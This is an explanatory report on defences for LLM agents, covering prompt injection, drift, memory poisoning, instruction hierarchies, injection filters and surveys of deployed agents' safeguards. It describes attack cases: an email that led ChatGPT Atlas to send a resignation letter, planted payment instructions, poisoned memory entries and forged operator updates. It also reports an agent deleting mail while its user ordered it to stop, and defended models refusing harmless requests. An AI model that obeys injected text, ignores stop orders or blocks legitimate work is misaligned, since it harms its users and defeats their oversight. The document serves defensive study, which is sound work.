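# Published defences for LLM agents: which are used in production, and why others are not

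## How LLM agents fail, and what counts as deploying a defence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM agent is a system in which an LLM chooses steps and carries them out with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes agents as LLMs "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Academic definitions are stricter. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) requires that the system take in input from its surroundings, plan over several steps, call external tools, and update its state or memory after acting.

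An agent's errors can have wider effects than a chatbot's because agents take actions, such as sending emails or deleting files. Researchers have published many papers on these failures. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 78 papers, up to October 2025, on attacks and defences for prompt injection alone. Companies that build and run agents have adopted some of the published defences, in various forms, but not others.

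### One pass through the loop

Suppose an office assistant can search an employee's mailbox, read the messages and send replies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses nearly the same example, called Email-Bot. The employee asks the assistant to summarise that morning's mail and answer anything urgent.

The agent framework, which some companies call a harness, is the software around the model. It first assembles the model's input, called the context, from the developer's standing instructions (the base instructions), the employee's request and any relevant notes from persistent memory, where the agent stores information for later sessions. A base instruction might be never to send salary data outside the company. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters, such as a mailbox search for unread messages since midnight. The model cannot access the mailbox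 itself, so the framework runs the search and adds the result, such as the text of eleven emails, to the context. The model runs again on the whole context and writes the next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, and the framework may then save a note for next time.

Wang and colleagues sort what enters this loop by how far an operator can trust it. They treat the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, since nobody on the operator's side controls what arrives in an inbox or appears on a web page. Documents from a connected database and the model's training data fall in between. All of these end up in one context, and the framework neither separates them by default nor isolates the agent. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for companies, notes that isolation depends on the environment in which the agent runs and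 the controls around it.

### Three ways the assistant can fail

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or email, and that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker needs only the employee's email address to try this on the office assistant. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI found with an automated attacker it had trained for the purpose. The attacker placed an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

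Attackers have also begun to plant such text on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two scans of the web, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. They found text ranging from pranks to complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents with payment tools. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

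Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour away from its instructions or earlier conduct, and it doesn't require an attacker. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every agent tested drifted more in long tasks that demanded adaptation and put the agent under pressure to change its goal. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), used a simulated hedge fund and found that recent models drifted much less under such pressure. But the same models often drifted when their context contained the work of a weaker agent that had already done so.

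An email agent can lose an instruction because the inbox is too large. When the emails fill the context, the framework uses context compaction, replacing the long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The summary may leave out an instruction. In February 2026 this happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In the post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It went on deleting mail while she typed orders to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. The loss here was sudden, whereas drift in experiments builds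 up over many steps, but in both cases an agent departs from a standing instruction although nobody has attacked it.

The third failure is a false or malicious entry in persistent memory. Suppose an attacker's email says that the accounts department has a new address, and the assistant saves this as a fact. The next morning the email is no longer in the context, but the note is, with no record of its source. Weeks later the employee asks the assistant to forward an invoice to accounts, and the assistant sends it to the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the same pattern starting from a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search, and adds that there may be nothing to notice either when the entry is saved or when it takes effect. One attack in the survey got entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time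 through queries alone. An honest error can do similar damage, for example if the assistant misreads a thread and records the wrong person as head of a project.

### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no place to apply such a fix. Everything in the context becomes a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

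Frameworks attach role labels that mark text as coming from the user or from a tool result. But the labels are part of the sequence, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev et al., 2024) tested how much weight models give the labels by putting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model that separates the two well follows the instruction in the first case and treats it as text in the second. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in the same family. Those models are now old, and the researchers called their own protocol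 naive. *ASIDE* (2025) applies the same measure to an attempt to build the separation into the model's architecture.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests a reason why labels do so little. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained small classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. On real conversations, these classifiers mostly tracked how a passage sounded, even where its label was wrong. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose with measured role confusion, from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An agent can therefore give an email some of the employee's authority because it sounds like the employee.

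David C concludes that developers should treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that outsiders can trick into acting for them, and should limit what it can do. OpenAI also expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Both judgements concern models that read one undivided stream of tokens, and might not hold for a different architecture.

### Private data, untrusted content and outward actions

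An injected instruction does little harm to an agent that can only write summaries. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the best-known account of the combinations of capabilities that make an agent dangerous. An attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to the data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The office assistant meets all three conditions because its mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and sending mail is part of the job.

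Meta turned this into a design rule in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start afresh with an empty context, the agent should not run without a person's approval or another reliable check on its actions. Meta gives three options for Email-Bot. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds nothing of value. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it is sent. Each option removes something users want. For example, an assistant that ignores strangers would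 be of little use to a sales team.

The third property is broader than Willison's, since "change state" also covers deletions and payments. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of its researchers explained that property B covers every system that matters to the user's security. That answers the objection but leaves each developer to decide which systems matter. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, calls both frameworks helpful heuristics in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), and points to research in which attacks worked with only two of the properties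 present.

Meta states that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. Yue had asked the agent to get her approval before any action, but her request existed only as text in the context, where compaction could remove it. Her case suggests that the confirmation step also needs to be in the framework's own code, which compaction does not affect.

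### Six kinds of defence and how to score them

The published defences fall into six main kinds:

- Protected base instructions give the developer's standing instructions priority over whatever the agent reads later, often by training the model to rank its sources, as in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026).
- Injection filters are separate classifiers or models that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads.
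- Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and checks the labels before allowing an action.
- Sandboxes limit which files, networks and commands an agent can reach, and approvals hold back chosen actions until a person agrees.
- Drift monitoring compares an agent's conduct with its instructions or its earlier behaviour and raises an alarm when they diverge.
- Memory resets clear an agent's memory or restore an earlier version, on a schedule or after a warning sign.

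The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on how the testers attack, including how many attempts they make and by what route. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures for injections in material an agent reads. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% and 20.0% of the time. If attempts on Sol were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured 20.0% is lower, which suggests that successes cluster on certain test cases, so a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection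 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those in content that an agent processed.

An assistant that does nothing has a low attack success rate, so researchers also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Over-defence means blocking legitimate content or actions, which lowers utility. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some defences that control an agent's actions tripled the running cost, and others stopped the agent so early that it was useless for complex work. Wang and colleagues also criticise the common benchmarks because the user's prompt usually specifies the whole task. A defence that ignores everything in the inbox does well on such a benchmark, but it would fail if an employee asked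 the agent to answer any urgent emails.

### Four levels of adoption

The statement that a company has "deployed" a defence can describe quite different situations. Four levels help to separate them.

| Level | What it means | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Published with code | Researchers have described the defence and released a version that others can run | The paper and its code |
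| Available as an option | A product or framework includes the defence, but someone has to switch it on | Product documents, source code |
| On by default | Users get the defence without doing anything | Product documents, inspection of a fresh installation |
| Confirmed by outside testing | People independent of the maker have tested the working product, and the defence held | Audits, penetration tests, independent research |

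ChatGPT Atlas had defences at two of these levels in December 2025. Users could choose a logged-out mode, recommended by OpenAI, in which the agent works without access to their accounts. OpenAI had also moved all Atlas users to a model with extra training against injections, and the agent was designed to ask for confirmation before it sent an email or completed a purchase. That model reached every user without any public code, so a defence can skip the first level.

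Outside testing can contradict a product's description. OpenAI's security chief announced a "Watch Mode" that would pause the agent if the user looked away from a sensitive site. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent carried on both times. His check was informal and took place days after the launch, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since.

Papers show how a defence works and how it performed under conditions that its inventors chose, but they are weak evidence of adoption. Chu cautions that the 18 defence papers in the survey are not a list of what industry uses, and that the search left out most vendor advisories and red-team reports. Surveys also differ on the balance between attack and defence papers. Hossain and colleagues found 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper, while only 37 of the 78 papers that Wang and colleagues collected are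 about attacks. Hossain and colleagues also warn that successful results are more likely to be published, which would make defences look better than they are.

Product documents can show whether a feature exists and is on by default, but they rarely show how many customers leave it on. Finding that out requires asking the teams that run agents, as surveys do. Surveys can also show why a team rejected a defence, but they rely on self-reports, and "we filter inputs" may mean a trained classifier or a list of forbidden phrases. Audits and penetration tests examine the working system, but their results apply only to the version and configuration tested, and a clean report means only that those testers did not get through in the time they had.

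## What the makers of deployed agents document

Two surveys have collected what developers publish about the defences in their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents in detail, and the security company Adversa AI scored 100 agents in June 2026. Both teams worked from public information and neither attacked an agent, so their results cannot show whether a defence works.

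### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The Index appeared in February 2026 and covers products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Its researchers, from MIT, Cambridge, Harvard and other institutions, started with 95 candidates. They kept general-purpose products that can act with little supervision, that customers can run without engineering skills, and that attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. The final 30 are:

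- 12 chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code;
- 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet;
- 13 enterprise products, mostly platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce on which companies set up their own agents.

Coding-only tools, developer frameworks and companies' internal agents fall outside the Index.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including eight on safety, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers read documentation, websites and published papers, and opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. They sent draft entries to the developers, who had four weeks to correct them. About 23% replied in some form, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The MATS Research programme paid stipends to two of the authors.

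The main counts on safety, in which one agent can appear in several rows, are:

| What public information showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Built-in limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information. The share of empty fields was highest for enterprise products (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

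Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system card, a developer's published report on safety tests, but that count may be too high. Claude Code is one of the four, yet its entry in the paper cites the card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two agent-specific cards. Whether a card describes the agent or only its model matters because a model's test results do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a framework adds.

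### Built-in protection and protection left to the customer

Makers document injection defences and limits on tools mainly for consumer products. Platforms such as Zapier, Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer optional guardrail modules, with little published about built-in protection. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise products describes guardrails customers can set up, but no sandbox or other containment.

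The split largely depends on who controls each part of the agent. OpenAI supplies the model behind ChatGPT Agent, the framework around it and the hosted virtual computer it runs on, so it can require the user's approval at a checkout and limit the terminal's network access for everyone. HubSpot, whose Breeze platform builds agents for sales and marketing teams, supplies the framework but takes its models from OpenAI and leaves much of the configuration to customers. It cannot anticipate every way customers will use their agents, and they have no way to inspect how the model behaves.

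HubSpot's Breeze agents need approval for actions by default, but a customer can set an agent to start automatically when a record changes, and it can then work in the background without approval. HubSpot lists compliance certificates and mentions a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the test. A buyer would have to ask HubSpot for them or test the finished agent.

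Not all consumer products have strong protection. The Index contains 17 chat and browser agents, so even if all seven documented injection defences belonged to these agents, fewer than half would be covered. Perplexity has published research on detecting injections for browser agents, but the Index's researchers found no sandbox or safety evaluation for Comet. Once the user has given Comet a task, it works without approval steps. Outside security researchers reported several injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025.

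### How the AI Risk Quadrant scores agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) covers more agents in less depth. All three authors list Adversa AI as an affiliation, and contributors came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, the US standards institute NIST and several industry groups. Adversa AI led and published the project, and its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), names no outside funder. The company also sells security software for coding agents, one of the two classes that came out worst, so it gains from alarming results. However, it has published its scoring rules, which lets others check them.

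SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* gives the wrong impression in its headline, since the project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rules out any penetration test or hands-on audit. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated pipeline of AI models gathers public evidence on each agent and computes the scores. People then review flagged results and approve the final list. Each agent receives three scores:

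- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, measures how easily an attacker could compromise the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, such as outside data and the running of tools, and rises when researchers have published attacks on that product.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, measures the damage a compromised agent could do, based on six factors such as running code and access to passwords.
- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, adds up to three points each for input guardrails, isolation, action controls, output guardrails and monitoring.

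A single composite score combines them:

B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals one and the composite is B. A larger attack surface lowers the composite when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7. Adversa treats a higher composite as better, because the formula is meant to reward capability that comes with matching defences. But B multiplies everything else, so a powerful agent with weak defences can score higher than a modest one with adequate defences. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, has a composite of 4.19, with a blast radius of 6.75 and only 2 points for defence. Agentforce has a composite of 3.38, with a blast radius of 3.38 and 7 points for defence. The separate defence score is a more useful guide to how well an agent is protected.

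The report also sorts agents into four groups by attack surface and defence:

| Group | Attack surface | Defence | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Under 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Under 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Under 5 | Under 7 | 16% |

Most coverage led with the first row, as in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. However, 44% of the agents reach the threshold for defence. The Tight Operators miss the top group only because they have a smaller attack surface, which is not a security failing.

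### Coding and computer-use agents

Coding agents write and run software, and computer agents operate a whole desktop. Neelou and colleagues found that these two classes had the widest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the weakest defences. No computer agent scored any points for output guardrails, such as blocking channels that could leak data. Computer agents also had the lowest average score for isolation, the control the report recommends most strongly for buyers.

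Two of Adversa's scoring rules greatly lower the scores of such products. A sandbox that users must switch on gets no points, because Adversa scores the default configuration. An approval system that a user can bypass in one step, for example with a setting that accepts every action, gets at most one point out of three, however detailed its permissions are. Both rules are defensible, since many users keep the defaults and a bypass removes the protection. But under these rules, a product can score low even if its careful users are fairly well protected.

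The class averages also hide large differences. Autonomous coding tools averaged 8.1 for attack surface, against 5.6 for assistants that work alongside a programmer. Adversa warns that the exact ranking of classes is not robust, since a few agents can shift an average. The report claims that running tools "explains 76%" of the variation in blast radius, but that figure is partly a result of the formula, in which code execution and file access make up 35% of the score.

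### What the 98% and the 83% measure

The report's most quoted figure is that 98% of agents meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Adversa counts an agent if it has these capabilities by default, regardless of its defences. Since 44 of the 100 agents reach the defence threshold and only two do not meet all three conditions, at least 42 count as both exposed and adequately defended. One is Anthropic's Claude, which Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks* places among the Tight Operators with 7 points for defence.

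The press release used the same figure to claim that 98% of agents "ship critically vulnerable out of the box", which the scoring does not support. The figure does show that vendors very rarely protect an agent by leaving out one of the three capabilities, as Meta's rule would often require. The figure is high partly because Adversa included only products with at least two agentic features, such as using tools or acting autonomously. An agent with those features will usually have data to read and somewhere to send it.

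The second figure is that 83% of claimed defences, counted by the defence points Adversa awarded, lack independent verification. The other 17% had support from published research, inspectable code or documented compliance. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that verification means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. An unverified defence has therefore not necessarily failed a test, or even been tested. Many of the unverified points presumably rest on the vendor's own description or on inferences from the product's design, both of which the scoring rules accept for lower scores.

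The 17% may itself overstate proven defences because it includes compliance evidence. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences when they excluded monitoring. However, the rules penalise closed products, since a vendor that keeps a strong filter secret cannot earn full marks. Public scrutiny can also put a product at a disadvantage to one that nobody has examined, because each published attack raises its attack surface.

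### Absent, undocumented or switched off

In the Index, Staufer and colleagues use "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. The nine agents without documented guardrails may therefore have some that their developers keep private, and companies may have run safety tests without publishing them. Developers could have corrected such gaps when they received the drafts, but few gave substantive comments, so the lack of corrections is little evidence that the entries are complete.

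The AI Agent Index lists "None found" for sandboxing in Agentforce, whereas Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* rates it a Fortified Leader, with exactly the 7 points required. The Index's field covers containment specific to the agent, beyond a hosted product's general infrastructure, so it can be empty even when an agent inherits protections from its business platform. Adversa gives credit for those inherited protections, such as the separation of one customer's data from another's. That separation would not stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection from sending out the data of the customer it works for.

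The two surveys differ in the other direction on Claude Code. The Index found a documented sandbox that restricts both file and network access, along with approval for commands and edits. But users have to turn the sandbox on with a command, and Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* rates the product's default defences near the minimum. The two descriptions can both be right, since the Index records what a product offers. The security consultancy NCC Group, which examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, also notes that sandboxing is off by default in some coding agents and works differently on different operating systems. Of the 30 agents in the Index, nine have a documented sandbox, but fewer may have one that is on by default.

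These sources may also be out of date. The Index's website still presents the 2025 edition as the latest, and in late November 2026 Adversa AI's site still carried its June report, although the company considers quarterly updates the minimum for accuracy. Adversa's *Claude Cowork Agent Security Risks* describes an agent that by default runs commands directly on the user's computer, without a container or virtual machine. An Anthropic engineering article on containing its agents includes Cowork among three products for which the company has designed isolation. The two accounts may concern different versions or different parts of the product, and someone would have to inspect a fresh installation to see which one matches what users get now.

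## Protected base instructions and injection filters

Protected base instructions and injection filters work only on the text that passes through the model, and leave the agent's tools and permissions unchanged. Researchers designed several of these methods for simpler applications, such as summarising a document, and some have worked less well in agents.

### Repeating instructions and marking untrusted text

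The simplest measure is for the framework to repeat the instructions after each tool call, so that a recent copy is always close to the point where the model chooses its next step. Otherwise, late in a long run, the office assistant's rule about salary data may be tens of thousands of tokens away from the email the assistant is reading. Repeating 500 tokens of instructions over 40 tool calls adds 20,000 tokens, unless the framework deletes older copies. Repetition may help a model that loses track of a rule, but it probably does less against an attacker, since written warnings alone have performed poorly in tests.

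Spotlighting marks untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions developed at Microsoft. In each, the system prompt explains how the text is marked and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it.

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
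- Encoding converts the document to base64, which looks like a random string of letters and digits but which a capable model can read.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed more than half the time when summarising them, and a warning in the system prompt made little difference. Delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not GPT-4, much worse at ordinary language tasks. The researchers advise against delimiters because more effective versions are also easy to implement. They also note that an attacker who learns the delimiter could forge it. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and a one-keyword attack is much simpler than an email written to deceive an assistant.

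Google tried a variant of datamarking on emails in Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the markers breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. Hines and colleagues thought datamarking worked because the marks show the model where the text came from. Both explanations could be right, since Google's markers split words and datamarking's do not. If Google's explanation is the main one, the protection depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Google expected it to work poorly in some languages.

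### Training a model to rank its sources

Training can make a model more likely to obey the right source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranks system messages highest, user messages next, and tool outputs lowest. The model should ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones and follow the rest.

The researchers needed training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they had an LLM write a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", split it into parts, and placed the parts at different priority levels. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They also trained a second model to write injections, inserted these into search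 results, and trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without them.

Training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on every main test, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. It also worked far better than a system prompt that explained the ranking. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks, but otherwise followed compatible instructions almost as well as before.

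OpenAI used the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, as Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) note in *StruQ*, a paper on a related defence. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested that model and found that common injections still worked. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

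OpenAI now uses four instruction levels, with the developer between the system and the user. Its 2026 training set, IH-Challenge, pairs a simple rule from a higher level with a lower-level message designed to make the model break it. A short program, rather than another LLM, checks each answer. In one internal test, training GPT-5 Mini on this set raised the share of conflicts between system and user that it resolved correctly from 84% to 95%. The share for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The training also lowered the model's preference score, a measure of general answer quality, from 0.46 to 0.40.

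Real agents may need a finer ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and penalises violations by severity. Earlier published recipes did neither. Coding agents seem to be the hardest case. Vaughan (2026), in *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, discusses a July 2026 benchmark by McCauley, Kan and Martin in which the gap between the intended ranking and models' behaviour was widest in coding. One likely reason is that a coding agent must follow some instructions it finds in files, such as how to run a project's tests. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output, which would make such work difficult.

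### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ replaces the ranking with a single division between the prompt, which the model should obey, and the data, which it should only process. The application passes the two separately. A front-end program joins them with reserved separator tokens and removes anything in the data that imitates a separator. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with extra instructions in the data, rewarding answers that ignored them. On Llama and Mistral models, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

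*SecAlign* (2024) kept the division but changed the training. Each example contains a good answer, which responds to the real prompt, and a bad one, which responds to the injection. If the prompt asks for an omelette recipe and the data also contains a question about yoga, the recipe is the good answer and the history of yoga the bad one. Training minimises this loss:

−log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

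Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, compared with the original model.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks with attacks planted in tool results. Utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's request. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

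Meta-SecAlign puts about half the practice injections at the start of the data. It also uses the original model's own answers as training examples, because answers from an older model had shifted the model's style. With both changes, the Llama model's utility on AgentDojo was 84.5%, higher than without the defence, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The gain in utility seems specific to that Llama version. Utility fell by one to two percentage points on three other models, which is a more realistic guide to the defence's effect on utility.

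The researchers also ran the same tests on closed models as a rough comparison. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. But on a test of whether a model obeys unrelated instructions in ordinary data, GPT-5 obeyed 52.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%, compared with 4.0% for the defended Llama. The makers of closed models may have focused on defending against attacks on agents, where obeying an injection does the most harm. A low attack success rate on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model separates instructions from data in general.

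Meta-SecAlign also assumes that the framework labels every input correctly, and attacks tailored to the model still succeed far more often than fixed ones.

### How compaction deletes a rule

None of this training helps if the rule is no longer in the context. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) measured how often compaction removes a rule and what the agent does next. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. The main experiment tested every combination of seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions three times, for a total of 1,323 runs.

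No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. In a five-model analysis that included attacks on the summary, agents broke 38% of the rules the summary dropped and none of the rules it kept.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of runs when it acted on DeepSeek's summary and 7% when it acted on its own. Its good result in the main experiment therefore came from writing better summaries. A team that uses a cheaper model for compaction could make an otherwise compliant agent break rules more often.

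Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for matters such as leaking passwords, which models often refuse anyway. In a smaller test on company-specific rules, violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that compaction left alone, but rose by 50 points when it was a standing instruction from the user. Summer Yue's request to OpenClaw was also a standing user instruction.

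Chen got the 30% figure by setting a tight word limit for the summaries and ending every test with a forbidden request, so it does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. With a limit of 300 words, the rate was 7%. However, the problem also appeared in the memory components of existing frameworks. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rules in 19 of 20 runs.

An attacker can also cause the loss by planting a note that tells the summariser to omit old policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the first version of this attack but broke the rules in 65% of runs when the note presented the omission as a way to save tokens.

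### Pinned rules and executable checks

Chen's remedy is Constraint Pinning. The framework keeps the rules in a separate store, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and then checks that they are still there. The rules in the experiment took up about 47 tokens, and pinning them returned violations to 0% for all seven models. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rules were in the context but not pinned.

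Pinning a rule keeps it in the context but does not ensure that the model obeys it. When Chen added a recent message with a forged operator update cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced violations only to 10%. Real and forged updates are both text in the same context, so the operator would need a separate channel for changes.

Developers can enforce some rules in code. Coding agents, for example, often take standing instructions from a text file in the project. A developer can turn a line such as "never email outside the company" into code that checks every call to the email tool and rejects outside addresses. The framework keeps this rule outside the context, so compaction cannot remove it and a forged update cannot change it. Chen's scoring program shows that this is practical for some rules. It recognised forbidden recipients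 and purchases over $100 from the tool call alone, so the same code could have blocked those calls.

This approach is limited because someone has to write the check, and many instructions are too vague to check in code. "Be tactful with upset customers", for example, would have to stay in the prompt. A sensible division is to use code for rules about recipients, amounts and deletions, and to pin the other instructions in the prompt.

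### How injection filters work

Meta's filters are the best documented. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source package that Meta uses in production. Its main filter, PromptGuard 2, is a small language model that scores each passage, and the package can drop any passage that scores above a threshold before the agent reads it. The filter's larger version takes about 92 milliseconds per passage on a data-centre graphics chip, and the smaller one takes about 19.

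Meta built the first PromptGuard to detect any text that might redirect an agent. It raised too many false alarms, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a normal request in another. To classify "Please send the invoice to this address" correctly, a filter would need information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit tricks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. On Meta's private English test set, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the first version.

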